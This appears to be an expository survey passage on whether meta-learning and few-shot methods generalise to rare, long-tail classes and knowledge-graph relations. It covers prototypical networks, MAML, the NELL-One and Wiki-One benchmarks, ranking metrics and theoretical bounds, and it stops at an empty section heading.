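# Meta-learning for rare classes and relations: do few-shot methods generalise to the long tail?

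## Meta-learning, rare classes and the question

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model trains on many small tasks so that it can later learn a new task from a few examples. An ordinary image classifier trains on one large collection of labelled pictures and learns to name only the classes in that collection. A meta-learner trains on thousands of small tasks instead. In one task, it might receive a few pictures of each of five animals and sort further pictures among the five; the next task uses five other animals. Researchers hope the model's skill at using examples carries over to tasks with new animals. Few-shot learning is a broader term for learning a class from a handful of labelled examples by any method, including meta-learning.

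Meta-learning appeals to people building large catalogues because most classes in real catalogues have very little data. A model could train on the common classes and then learn each rare one from the few examples that exist. But it may do well on new classes simply because they resemble the ones it trained on, and a rare class may not resemble any of them. The question is whether methods trained this way work on rare classes or mainly reuse patterns from frequent ones.

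### What a long tail looks like

iNaturalist is a website and app where people post photographs of wild organisms and other users help to identify them. A staff post, iNaturalist's *iNat Staff Mt Tam Hike* (2022), ranked every species on the site by its number of observations. At the bottom were 243,544 species, 65% of the total, with between one and fifteen observations each. The five most popular species had about as many observations as all of those together.

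iNaturalist has since grown to more than 300 million observations and 550,000 species, according to its home page, *A Community for Naturalists*. The computer vision model that suggests identifications to users covers only 112,613 taxa, mostly species, according to iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026), so roughly four in five documented species have no class of their own. A species needs at least 100 photographs and 60 observations to be included, according to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?* (2024). If no species in a genus qualifies, staff may train the model on the genus as a whole.

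Statisticians call this shape a long-tailed distribution. A few classes, the head, account for most of the examples, and the many classes in the tail have very few each. Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, found it in iNaturalist's data, in bird photographs from the site eBird and in a survey of Pasadena's street trees. On the curve they fitted to the eBird counts, a species twice as far down the ranking by image count has about a fifth fewer images in the head and about 70% fewer in the tail. No natural boundary separates head from tail, so researchers choose a cutoff for each study.

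Knowledge graphs have a long tail too. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Paris, capital of, France). (The "tail entity" is the last item of the triple and is unrelated to the long tail.) Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *One-Shot Relational Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, plotted how often each relation occurs in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, and found that a large portion of the relations had only a few triples. They pointed out that automatic completion would help most with these relations, since they have the most facts missing. Newly added relations also start with few triples, however common they later become. The same problem arises when a program has to read a sentence and decide which relation connects two people or places in it.

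### Episodes

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard way of training a meta-learner in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*. Their principle was that training should match the test, so if the test will present a few examples of unfamiliar classes, every training step should too.

Each training step is an episode. The training program draws N classes at random and takes K labelled examples of each. These N × K examples form the support set, which the model may learn from. The program then draws more examples of the same classes, the query set, for the model to classify. It updates the model's weights based on the errors on the query set, then makes a new random draw for the next episode. An episode with five classes and one support example of each is called "5-way 1-shot", and random guessing is right 20% of the time.

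Researchers set some classes aside from the start for the test. The popular benchmark miniImageNet has 100 classes of photograph with 600 pictures each. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) uses a common split of 64 classes for meta-training, 16 for validation (deciding when to stop training, for instance) and 20 for meta-testing, which supply the episodes for the final score. The 64 training classes yield more than 7.6 million different groups of five, but the tasks built from these groups all draw on the same 64 classes.

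In few-shot learning on knowledge graphs, each episode usually concerns a single relation. The support set holds K known triples of that relation, and each query gives a head entity for which the model must rank the correct tail entity above other candidates. The meta-test relations do not occur in training, but the entities can. *Exploring the Limits of Few-Shot Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (Jambor, Teru and colleagues, 2021) describes a setting in which every entity in a test task has already appeared in the training tasks. A model can therefore learn a great deal about Paris and France before it is given any example of the new relation between them.

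### Prototypical networks

Snell and colleagues proposed one of the simplest methods that works. A neural network $f_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, turns each picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, which one can treat as a point in space. For each class $k$ the method averages the embeddings of that class's support examples $S_k$ to get a prototype:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f_\phi(x_i)$$

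A query $x$ then goes to the class with the nearest prototype. To get probabilities, the method compares the squared distances $d$:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(f_\phi(x), c_k))}{\sum_{j}\exp(-d(f_\phi(x), c_j))}$$

Suppose embeddings have two numbers (on miniImageNet they had 1,600), and take a 3-way 2-shot episode with herons, owls and finches. The two herons land at (0, 0) and (2, 0), so the heron prototype is their mean, (1, 0). The owls land at (2, 2) and (4, 2), with prototype (3, 2), and the finches at (0, 3) and (0, 5), with prototype (0, 4). A query picture lands at (1, 1). Its squared distances to the heron, owl and finch prototypes are 1, 5 and 10, so the method classifies it as a heron with a probability of about 98%.

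During training, the program compares that answer with the true label. If the bird was an owl, the loss is large, and gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ so that similar pictures are later placed nearer to other owls. After meta-training the weights stay fixed, and adding a new class only requires averaging the embeddings of its examples.

In 5-way tests on miniImageNet, Snell and colleagues reached 49.4% accuracy with one example per class and 68.2% with five. They departed from the principle of matching training to test only in the number of classes, training on episodes with 20 or 30 because the harder task gave better 5-way results.

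The network learns its embedding space entirely from the meta-training classes, and the support examples alone then determine where the prototypes sit in that space. If two rare gull species differ only in leg colour, and no training episode required telling classes apart by leg colour, the network may have learned to ignore it. The two prototypes would then almost coincide, and more examples of either species would not separate them.

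### MAML

The other basic method does change the weights for each new task. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (MAML), Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) looked for initial weights $\theta$ from which a step or two of ordinary gradient descent on a few examples gives a good model for the task.

Training runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the program takes a task $i$, measures the loss $L$ on its support set $S_i$, and moves the weights a step of size $\alpha$ downhill:

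$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{S_i}(\theta)$$

This gives each task its own adapted weights $\theta_i'$. The outer loop measures how well those adapted weights do on each task's query set $Q_i$, adds up the losses over a batch of tasks, and moves the shared starting point:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{Q_i}(\theta_i')$$

The outer step updates $\theta$, the weights before adaptation, to reduce the loss measured after adaptation. This makes $\theta$ a better starting point for learning, though $\theta$ may well be a poor model of any single task.

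A model with one weight shows the effect. Let each task have a best value $c$ and a loss of $(\theta - c)^2$ on both its sets, and let the training tasks have $c = 2$ and $c = 6$. Start at $\theta = 0$ with $\alpha = 0.25$. The inner step moves the weight to 1 for the first task and to 3 for the second, which leaves query losses of 1 and 9. An outer step with $\beta = 0.1$ then moves the starting point from 0 to 0.4. Repeated outer steps move it to 4, midway between the tasks, and from there a single inner step brings the weight within 1 of either task's best value. For a new task with $c = 20$, the same single step moves the weight from 4 to 12, which is still 8 short. Real networks have thousands or millions of weights and less regular geometry, but how well a learned starting point works still depends on how similar the new task is to the training tasks.

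### New, few-labelled and rare

Papers on few-shot learning often begin by discussing the long tail but then test on something else. A class can be new to the model (absent from training), few-labelled (the model gets only a handful of labelled examples of it), or rare in the world (few examples exist for anybody to collect). These properties do not always occur together.

Vinyals and colleagues removed all 118 classes of dog from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a model on everything else. They then tested whether it could distinguish five kinds of dog given one picture of each. The dogs were new to the model and had few labels, but they were not rare. Nearly every few-shot image test likewise uses frequent classes with most of their labels hidden. In miniImageNet, for example, each test class has 600 pictures, but an episode gives the model only one or five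 labelled examples.

A species with ten photographs in an ordinary training set is the reverse case, since it is rare and has few labelled examples but is not new. A species like the frosted phoenix, a New Zealand moth that had gone unseen for decades until a tourist came across one, would have all three properties if a model had to learn it from that tourist's pictures.

The usual definition of few-shot link prediction does not require the new relation to be rare. The survey *Beyond Transduction* (2023) defines K-shot link prediction by the number K of example triples for the new relation, which must be far smaller than the number available for the relations in training. Even a very common relation meets this definition if researchers hide most of its triples.

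There are good reasons to think that learning a rare class differs from learning a common class cut down to five examples, even though the model sees five either way. Five pictures drawn at random from 600 are a fair sample of the class, and a researcher can redraw them for hundreds of episodes to average out the bad luck. When only five pictures exist, they can't be redrawn, and on iNaturalist they may all come from one observation of one animal. Common classes are also more likely to have close relatives among the training classes. And a real catalogue contains common and rare classes side by side, whereas few-shot benchmarks use a few classes that are all equally small, as Wertheimer and Hariharan (2019) objected in *Few-Shot Learning with Localization in Realistic Settings*. Ordinary benchmarks err the other way. Rangwani (2024) notes in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* that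 their curators often balance the classes by hand and throw away good labelled data to do it.

The dog results also show that a class can be hard for reasons unrelated to rarity. When Vinyals and colleagues matched pictures using the features of an ordinary classifier, they got 87.6% right on 118 classes removed at random and 59.8% on the dogs. Dog breeds look alike, and a network that was never trained to separate them is unlikely to learn the features that distinguish them. Low scores on rare classes could have the same cause, so a fair test of rarity has to control for difficulty and unfamiliarity, which few tests do.

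### Two answers and what each predicts

One answer is that meta-learning teaches the model how to learn. The model would then rely mainly on the support examples, so removing them or replacing them with wrong ones should hurt performance a lot. The skill should also generalise to classes that are rarer than the training classes and different from them.

Alternatively, the model may have stored patterns common among frequent classes and may apply them to any new class. If so, altering the support examples should do little harm, because the model hardly uses them, and performance should drop sharply on rarer and different classes, where the stored patterns no longer fit.

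Both predictions need some care. In image classification, the labels within an episode are arbitrary, so "class 3" may be a heron in one episode and a telephone in the next. Without a support set the model can only guess, whichever answer is right, so a collapse in accuracy would not be evidence of learning to learn. The informative experiment keeps the examples to show which class is which, but stops them from changing anything deeper in the model. Knowledge graphs allow a cruder test because the answer to a query is a real entity that the model already represents, so Jambor and colleagues could just withhold the support information. The second prediction needs care because rare classes are not always different from common ones. A model that only reuses patterns can easily recognise a rare gull that looks much like a common gull, so success on it would not distinguish between the two answers.

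Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, trained MAML as usual but at test time let the inner loop adapt only the network's final layer, which assigns the labels. This lowered accuracy on miniImageNet from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The small drop strongly supports the view that MAML does well on this benchmark by reusing features it learned before seeing the new task. It provides little evidence about rare classes, because miniImageNet's training and test classes are equally common, and reusing features is not a problem if they suit the new class.

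When tested on datasets other than the training one, BOIL, a variant of MAML that adapts the body of the network instead of the final layer, outperforms both MAML and a version that adapts only the final layer. *Meta-ticket* (2022) takes this as a sign that feature reuse may not be the best strategy when the test data differ from the training data.

The two answers can both be partly true, of different methods or even of the same one. Finn and colleagues allowed for this when they introduced MAML, describing it both as building a representation that suits many tasks and as making the weights sensitive, so that a small change brings a large improvement. A prototypical network combines the two by design, with a fixed map and prototypes that depend entirely on the examples. We do not yet know how much of a method's success comes from each source, or whether the part that comes from frequent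 classes still helps when the class is rare.

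## How performance on rare classes and relations is measured

Most published evidence on few-shot learning in knowledge graphs comes from two benchmarks, NELL-One and Wiki-One. Xiong and colleagues built both in 2018, together with GMatching, a model that completes a relation from a single known triple. By their own account, they were the first to treat rare relations as a few-shot problem. Later papers have largely kept their data, relation selection method and evaluation metrics, so what the results show about rare relations depends heavily on those choices.

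### GMatching

Suppose the new relation is "capital of", the only known triple is (Paris, capital of, France), and the model has to complete (Nairobi, capital of, ?). An ordinary embedding model learns a list of numbers for each entity and each relation, and one triple gives it almost no data for learning the numbers for "capital of". GMatching instead measures how similar each candidate pair, such as (Nairobi, Kenya) or (Nairobi, Peru), is to (Paris, France) and ranks the candidates by that similarity, so it doesn't need numbers for the new relation.

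To compare pairs, the model needs a description of each entity. Its neighbour encoder builds one from the facts that directly involve the entity. Leonardo da Vinci, for instance, has the neighbour (occupation, painter). If $N_e$ is the set of neighbours of entity $e$, and $v_r$ and $v_n$ are the embeddings of the relation and the entity in one neighbour, the description is

$$f(N_e) = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{|N_e|}\sum_{(r,n)\in N_e}\left(W[v_r; v_n] + b\right)\right)$$

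The square brackets mean that the two embeddings are joined end to end, and the learned weights $W$ and $b$ are the same for every entity. Dividing by the number of neighbours keeps the descriptions of well-connected and poorly connected entities on a similar scale.

The model then joins the descriptions of Paris and France into one vector $s$, and those of Nairobi and a candidate into another, $q$. It could simply take the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge, but Xiong and colleagues found that this worked less well. Instead, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, revises the query vector several times with $s$ as an extra input. At step $k$ the network produces an output $h'_k$, and the model computes

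$$h_k = h'_k + q, \qquad \text{score}_k = \frac{h_k \cdot s}{\|h_k\|\,\|s\|}$$

The score after the last step decides the candidate's place in the ranking. Two steps worked best on NELL-One and four on Wiki-One.

Each GMatching training episode uses one triple of a relation as its support set and a batch of the relation's other triples as queries, and pairs each query with a false copy that has the wrong tail entity. The loss for each pair is $\max(0, \gamma + \text{score}^- - \text{score}^+)$, which reaches zero once the true triple scores higher than the false one by the margin $\gamma$. As in a prototypical network, the weights stay fixed after training, so GMatching can score triples of a new relation without the retraining that an ordinary embedding model usually needs. Its measure of similarity therefore comes from the background graph and the training relations.

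### Scores for a ranking

For each query, the model ranks the candidate answers. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the right answer's position. Hits@K is the share of queries whose right answer is in the top K. If the right answers to four queries come 1st, 2nd, 10th and 100th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.01) / 4, or about 0.40, while Hits@1 is 25% and Hits@10 is 75%. MRR depends mostly on the top few places. Moving an answer from 2nd to 1st adds 0.5 to the sum, while moving one from 100th to 10th adds only 0.09.

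The two scores can rank models differently. On NELL-One's sportsGameSport relation, which links a game to its sport, GMatching put the right sport in the top ten for every query, while ComplEx, an ordinary embedding model, did so for 48%. Yet ComplEx had the higher MRR, 0.466 to 0.424. It evidently ranked the right sport at or near the top for almost half the queries and far down the list for the rest.

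### Which relations the benchmarks call rare

NELL is a system that collects facts by reading web pages, and Wiki-One comes from Wikidata. Xiong and colleagues used the relations in each graph with more than 50 and fewer than 500 triples as few-shot tasks. They put all other relations into a background graph, which supplies the embeddings and neighbours.

| | NELL-One | Wiki-One |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 68,545 | 4,838,244 |
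| Triples | 181,109 | 5,859,240 |
| Relations | 358 | 822 |
| Few-shot relations | 67 | 183 |
| Training / validation / test | 51 / 5 / 11 | 133 / 16 / 34 |

A footnote gives the reason for the lower limit: "We want to have enough triples for evaluation." This makes sense for measurement, because a relation with four triples leaves only three queries after the model has received one as its example, and a score based on three queries is very noisy. But the limit also excludes the rarest relations, which made the problem seem pressing in the first place. The test relations are new to the model and come with few labelled examples, but they are only moderately rare, with at least 51 known triples each.

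The training relations in NELL-One and Wiki-One have 50 to 500 triples each, the same range as the test relations. These benchmarks therefore do not test transfer from frequent relations to rare ones, which is what meta-learning is meant to achieve. Frequent relations contribute through the background graph, which is used to learn the model's embeddings, but the episodes that train GMatching to use an example all involve relations about as common as those in the test. A high score shows that this ability carries over to different relations of similar frequency.

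### An average over eleven relations

Xiong and colleagues compared GMatching with four ordinary embedding models. They trained the embedding models on the background graph, all triples of the training relations and the one example triple of each test relation, so the comparison was fair in terms of data. For each approach, they picked the variant that did best on the validation relations. GMatching had a test MRR of 0.171 on NELL-One and 0.200 on Wiki-One, compared with 0.093 and 0.072 for the embedding models.

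The size of GMatching's lead on NELL-One depends partly on how the variants were chosen. Based on only five validation relations, the embedding model TransE was selected, and it scored 0.093 in the test. Another embedding model, RESCAL, would have scored 0.140. The best GMatching variant on the test relations scored 0.188, so comparing best with best shrinks the lead from 0.078 to 0.048. However, GMatching's advantage does not depend on good starting embeddings. A version that started from random embeddings still scored 0.151 on NELL-One and 0.198 on Wiki-One, more than any of the embedding models.

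The paper also breaks down the NELL-One result by relation, which few later papers do. The table shows the MRR of GMatching and of ComplEx when each has one example triple. The last column shows the MRR of ComplEx when it is trained in the standard way on 75% of each relation's triples and tested on the rest.

| Relation | Candidates | GMatching | ComplEx, one triple | ComplEx, 75% of triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
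| sportsGameSport | 123 | 0.424 | 0.466 | 0.139 |
| athleteInjuredHisBodypart | 299 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.330 |
| animalSuchAsInvertebrate | 786 | 0.447 | 0.333 | 0.555 |
| automobilemakerDealersInCountry | 1,084 | 0.453 | 0.245 | 0.396 |
| sportSchoolInCountry | 2,100 | 0.534 | 0.324 | 0.294 |
| politicianEndorsesPolitician | 2,160 | 0.093 | 0.026 | 0.194 |
| agriculturalProductFromCountry | 2,222 | 0.120 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
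| producedBy | 3,174 | 0.085 | 0.040 | 0.165 |
| automobilemakerDealersInCity | 5,716 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| teamCoach | 10,569 | 0.017 | 0.065 | 0.376 |
| geopoliticalLocationOfPerson | 11,618 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.284 |

GMatching's scores range from 0.017 to 0.534 across relations. Four relations contribute more than four fifths of the total, and the model mostly fails on the others. The researchers attribute its result on athleteInjuredHisBodypart to the entities having very few connections in the graph, which gives the neighbour encoder little information. This problem could be common in the tail if obscure relations tend to involve obscure entities.

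In an equally weighted average of 11 relations, one relation going from complete failure to complete success raises the result by 1/11, or 0.091. GMatching's average lead over ComplEx is smaller, at 0.060. Leaving out sportSchoolInCountry alone would lower GMatching's average from 0.205 to 0.172. If one treats the 11 relations as a random sample of relations of this kind, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about zero to 0.12. GMatching is probably better than ComplEx with one example, since it scores higher on eight of the 11 relations, but the sample is small.

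Nearly two thirds of the lead comes from two relations whose answers are countries, automobilemakerDealersInCountry and sportSchoolInCountry. A model might do fairly well on either by always ranking large, often-mentioned countries first, whatever example it received, and MRR would not distinguish this from learning the relation.

The unweighted mean of GMatching's 11 scores is 0.205, but the paper reports 0.185 for this variant. The reported figure is probably an average over queries, which gives more weight to relations with more triples. Under the selection rule, one relation can have almost ten times as many queries as another, so even a benchmark of rare relations may give the most weight to its most common ones.

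Xiong and colleagues also tried giving the models five triples per relation. ComplEx improved from 0.131 to 0.200 and GMatching only from 0.185 to 0.201, leaving them about level. On Hits@10, ComplEx was slightly ahead, with 32.5% to 31.1%. This looks like weak evidence that GMatching mainly reuses stored patterns, since a model that had learned how to learn should benefit from four more examples. The evidence is weak because GMatching was designed for a single example. Given five, it compared each candidate with every example separately and kept the highest score, so it had no way to combine them. Unlike ComplEx, it also did no further training on the new relation.

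### Candidates and sampled negatives

A rank is hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates were ranked. *Beyond Transduction* notes that models in few-shot link prediction rank only the entities that make sense for the relation. Xiong and colleagues selected these by type, so the candidates for a "capital of" query would all be countries. On NELL-One, the lists range from 123 to 11,618 candidates. Random ordering would give an expected MRR of about 0.044 on the shortest list and 0.0009 on the longest. GMatching's MRR of 0.424 on sportsGameSport, which has the shortest list, is about ten times chance, and its 0.028 on geopoliticalLocationOfPerson, which has the longest, is about 33 times chance. Some of the variation in MRR between relations therefore comes from the candidate lists rather than the model.

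Restricting the candidates by type also reveals part of the answer. A model could learn from (Paris, capital of, France) that the tail entity should be a country, and then which country it should be. But the candidate list already contains only countries, so the model needs the example less than it would if it had to search the whole graph.

Some evaluations of ranking models shorten the list further by comparing the right answer with only a random sample of wrong ones, called sampled negatives. This saves computing time but inflates the scores. Suppose 100 of 10,000 wrong candidates outrank the right answer, so it ranks 101st and has a reciprocal rank of 0.0099. In a random sample of 50 wrong candidates, an average of 0.5 outrank it. The same model then ranks the right answer first about 60% of the time, and the expected reciprocal rank is 0.79. An MRR of 0.5 on one candidate list may therefore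 be a worse result than 0.1 on another, and researchers can compare scores only if they used the same lists.

*Meta-Semantics Augmented Few-Shot Relational Learning* (2025) takes its candidate sets directly from GMatching, but other papers have changed the test. *Cognitive Knowledge Graph Reasoning for One-shot Relational Learning* (2019) found Wiki-One's background graph sparse and poorly connected, and removed the 41.3% of test facts whose two entities were five or more steps apart. Its Wiki-One scores therefore come from a different and presumably easier test. The removed facts involve the kind of poorly connected entities that GMatching struggled with.

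### What later papers report

*Relational Learning with Gated and Attentive Neighbor Aggregator* (2021), *Uncertainty-Aware Relational Graph Neural Network for Few-Shot Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) and *Meta-Semantics Augmented Few-Shot Relational Learning* all use the same rule of 50 to 500 triples and the original splits. *TA-KAND* (Gao, 2025) still used them in December 2025. The field has therefore been improving its scores on the same 11 and 34 test relations for seven years.

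The scores have risen. *Conjugate Relation Modeling for Few-Shot Knowledge Graph Completion* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported an MRR of 0.534 on NELL-One with five examples, compared with 0.176 for GMatching and 0.261 for MetaR, an early meta-learning method. The paper gave one MRR and one set of Hits@K figures per benchmark, with no breakdown by relation, so a reader cannot tell whether the new method learned to handle relations like teamCoach or improved further on the four that GMatching could already handle.

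The ranking of methods in the NELL-One table also depends on the score used. Their method leads by a wide margin on MRR, but its Hits@10 is 56.8%, below the 58.8% of the method from *Uncertainty-Aware Relational Graph Neural Network for Few-Shot Knowledge Graph Completion*. Their method's Hits@1 is 51.6%, so it ranks the right answer between second and tenth in only 5.2% of cases.

Copied baselines are another weakness. On NELL-One with five examples, Xiong and colleagues reported nearly equal scores for ComplEx, an ordinary embedding model, and GMatching, a few-shot method (0.200 and 0.201). Wang and colleagues say that all results in their table come from the original papers, but they list 0.239 and 0.176, which puts ComplEx clearly ahead. On Wiki-One, GMatching is far ahead in the same table, 0.263 to 0.070, so whether ordinary embedding models do better depends on the benchmark. Gao left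 these models out on the grounds that few-shot methods had already beaten them.

### Accuracy bands in image recognition

Research on long-tailed image recognition measures rarity more directly, by the number of training images each class has. A model trains on all classes together, and researchers report its accuracy separately for bands of classes. By the usual thresholds, a "many-shot" class has more than 100 training images, a "medium-shot" class 20 to 100 and a "few-shot" class fewer than 20. This evaluation does not use episodes, and the model has already seen the rare classes in training.

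The thresholds vary with the dataset. In *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning*, Lin and Yuan (2025) used the usual thresholds for most datasets but counted any CIFAR-10-LT class with fewer than 200 images as few-shot. CIFAR-10-LT is a small dataset with ten classes, made by removing images from a balanced dataset. In the common version, the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest has 50, an imbalance ratio of 100. None of these classes would be few-shot by the usual thresholds, so few-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT measures performance on classes that would count as medium or even many in other datasets.

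ImageNet-LT, a larger dataset of the same artificial kind, has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 images each. Wang, Lassila and Ali (2025), in *Solving the long-tailed distribution problem by exploiting the synergies and balance*, list 391 many-shot, 463 medium-shot and 146 few-shot classes. Ordinary training reaches 66.5% accuracy on many-shot classes, 39.0% on medium-shot, 8.6% on few-shot and 45.5% overall. The overall figure roughly matches an average that weights classes equally, but few-shot classes still carry only about a seventh of the weight.

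Accuracy by band can therefore show a trade-off that overall accuracy hides. In the same comparison, τ-norm, which rescales the classifier's weights after training, raises few-shot accuracy to 30.7% but lowers many-shot accuracy to 59.1%. The method that Wang, Lassila and Ali propose has higher overall accuracy than τ-norm, 50.5% to 49.4%, and keeps many-shot accuracy at 66.6%, but its few-shot accuracy is only 23.2%.

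Accuracy on few-shot classes is not always low. Lin and Yuan also tested on iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of 8,142 species with a natural long tail. RIDE, a method that combines several networks, scored 67.5% on many-shot species and 69.3% on few-shot ones, compared with 56.7% and 25.7% on ImageNet-LT. This may be because a rare species usually has close relatives in the training set, from which the network has already learned the useful features, while a rare class in ImageNet-LT may have none. The comparison does not test this explanation, and the datasets differ in other ways, but it does show that the number of training images alone is a poor guide to how hard a class is.

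### Rare relations in text

For relations in text, researchers often use a collection of New York Times articles known as NYT. Its labels come from distant supervision, in which a program finds sentences that mention two entities connected in a knowledge graph and labels them with that relation. Some labels are wrong, because a sentence can name a company and its founder without saying that he founded it. The classes are extremely uneven in size. Gou, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Distant Supervised Relation Extraction by Dynamic Neural Network*, counted 75,969 training examples for the relation between a place and a larger place containing it, and one for the relation between a shopping centre and its owner. Half the relations had fewer than 100 examples.

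The standard test of long-tail performance uses only test items whose relation has fewer than 100 training examples, or fewer than 200 in a looser version. The model ranks all the relations for each pair of entities, and researchers report Hits@K for K = 10, 15 and 20. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Long-tail Relation Extraction via Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Graph Convolution Networks*, explain that they chose such large values of K because these relations were so difficult for existing models.

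Hits@10 and Hits@20 are lenient tests on NYT, which has only 53 relations, including "no relation". Random ordering would put the right relation in the top 10 about 19% of the time and in the top 20 about 38% of the time. On relations with fewer than 100 examples, a standard neural model in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues scored below 5% on Hits@10, far worse than chance, and 40.7% on Hits@20. The model had apparently learned to rank frequent relations above rare ones almost regardless of the sentence.

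Zhang and colleagues reached 35.3% on Hits@10 with a model that applies what it learns about common relations to related rare ones. For example, it connects place of burial, which has 24 training examples, to place of death, which has many more. Gou and colleagues raised Hits@10 to 57.6% with a model that adjusts its weights to the types of the two entities. On Hits@15 the two methods are nearly level, at 62.4% and 62.1%. The choice of K therefore determines whether the later method counts as a large advance or none. In any case, a program that adds facts to a knowledge graph would need the right relation to rank first.

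These relations, like the rare image classes, occur in the training data. Episodic benchmarks such as FewRel, which tests relations in text, use relations absent from training but give each one the same number of sentences.

### Micro and macro averages

Zhang and colleagues averaged over relations because an average over test items generally gives the tail little weight. A micro average weights every test item equally, and a macro average weights every class equally. Suppose a test has 900 items from head classes, of which a model gets 90% right, and 100 items from tail classes, of which it gets 20% right. The micro average is (810 + 20) / 1,000, or 83%. Averaging the accuracies of the two groups with equal weight gives 55%. If the head consists of 5 equally large classes and the tail of 50, the macro average is only 26%.

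A micro average can also hide progress. If a new method doubles tail accuracy to 40% but loses two percentage points on the head, the micro average rises only from 83% to 83.2%, while the average of the two groups rises from 55% to 64%. Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone who uploads a photograph to an identification app is probably asking about a common species, so the micro average predicts their experience well. Someone filling gaps in a catalogue cares about every class, so the average of the two groups is more useful to them.

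Relation extraction papers usually report F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true relations that it finds. Micro F1 pools all test items, while macro F1 averages the scores for each relation, and the choice between them has changed conclusions. In a version of the New York Times data, *Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021) found that four relations accounted for 80% of the test items, and that models hardly differed on them. Most of the differences were in the remaining relations, some of which had an F1 of zero. Some changes to a model raised micro F1 but lowered macro F1.

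*Why only Micro-F1?* (2022) describes two relation classifiers, one of which scores higher on micro F1 and every other weighting except macro F1, where it scores lower. The paper recommends reporting macro F1 alongside an average weighted by class size and one whose weighting lies between the two. Its data also illustrate the drawback of macro averages, since one class strongly affected macro F1 but had a negligible effect on all the other weightings. A class with two test items can only score 0%, 50% or 100% accuracy, yet it counts as much in a macro average as a class with thousands.

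## What theory says about learning from frequent classes

A meta-learner minimises an average loss over tasks, so somebody has to decide which tasks go into the average and how much each one counts. The usual theory treats tasks as random draws from a distribution $p(T)$, much as ordinary learning theory treats examples. A task $T$ supplies a support set $S$ and a query set $Q$, and the objective is the expected query loss:

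$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(S,Q) \sim T}\left[L_Q(\theta, S)\right]$$

Here $L_Q(\theta, S)$ is the average loss on the queries after a model with weights $\theta$ has learned from $S$. Learning from $S$ means computing the prototypes in a prototypical network and taking the inner gradient step in MAML. Nobody can compute $R$, because it includes tasks that nobody has collected. Training minimises the average loss over the $n$ collected tasks, and a guarantee has to bound how much worse the model can do on new ones.

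### A bound for new tasks

Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, proved a standard guarantee of this kind. They assumed that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that all tasks, old and new, are independent draws from the same distribution. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{new-task error} \le \text{training error} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{D + D_i + \log\frac{2nm_i}{\delta}}{2(m_i-1)}} + \sqrt{\frac{D + \log\frac{2n}{\delta}}{2(n-1)}}$$

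Here $m_i$ is the number of examples in training task $i$. $D$ measures how far the knowledge learned from all the tasks is from a starting guess fixed before training, and $D_i$ measures how far the solution to task $i$ is from that shared knowledge. The sum in the middle shrinks as the training tasks get more examples. The last term depends on the number of tasks, and adding examples to the same tasks does not reduce it.

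NELL-One has 51 training relations. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $D = 0$, meaning that the learner has learned nothing from the tasks, the last term is already 0.28. For Wiki-One's 133 training relations it is 0.18, and reducing it to 0.05 would take almost 2,300 relations. Once $D$ exceeds about 92, the term for NELL-One passes 1 and the bound is uninformative, since no error can be larger than 1. Theory therefore offers little reassurance about benchmarks of this size, although a loose bound is not evidence that a method fails.

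In image classification the number that matters is the number of classes, since miniImageNet's many possible training episodes all reuse the same 64. Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, made this explicit by treating each class as one data point. They studied a network trained as an ordinary classifier that then assigns new classes by the nearest class average, as a prototypical network does. Apart from a term for how tightly the training classes cluster, their bound grows roughly in proportion to

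$$\frac{K^2}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}}$$

for $C$ training classes with $M$ examples each and $K$ examples of each new class. (They suspect that the $K^2$, which makes extra examples look harmful, is an artefact of the proof.) Ten times as many photographs of the same 64 classes would leave the second part at 1/8, and halving it would take 256 classes. Galanti and colleagues call their bounds loose, with good reason. A constant of 355 multiplies the class term in one step of the proof, which puts it far above 1 for 64 classes.

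*Improving Few-Shot Learning through Multi-task Representation Learning Theory* (2020) reports another error bound, for episodic training, that falls with the square root of the number of tasks and does not depend on the number of examples per task. The paper considers this bound of little practical help because it gives no way to reduce the error when more tasks are unavailable.

The bounds are tighter with more classes, but a long-tailed dataset has few frequent classes, although each has many examples. Training on the rare classes as well would raise $n$, but each would have a small $m_i$. In Amit and Meir's bound, with $D$ and $D_i$ at zero and 51 tasks, a relation with 500 triples contributes 0.12 to the average in the middle term, one with 50 contributes 0.34, and one with five contributes 1.07.

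### When rare classes come from a different distribution

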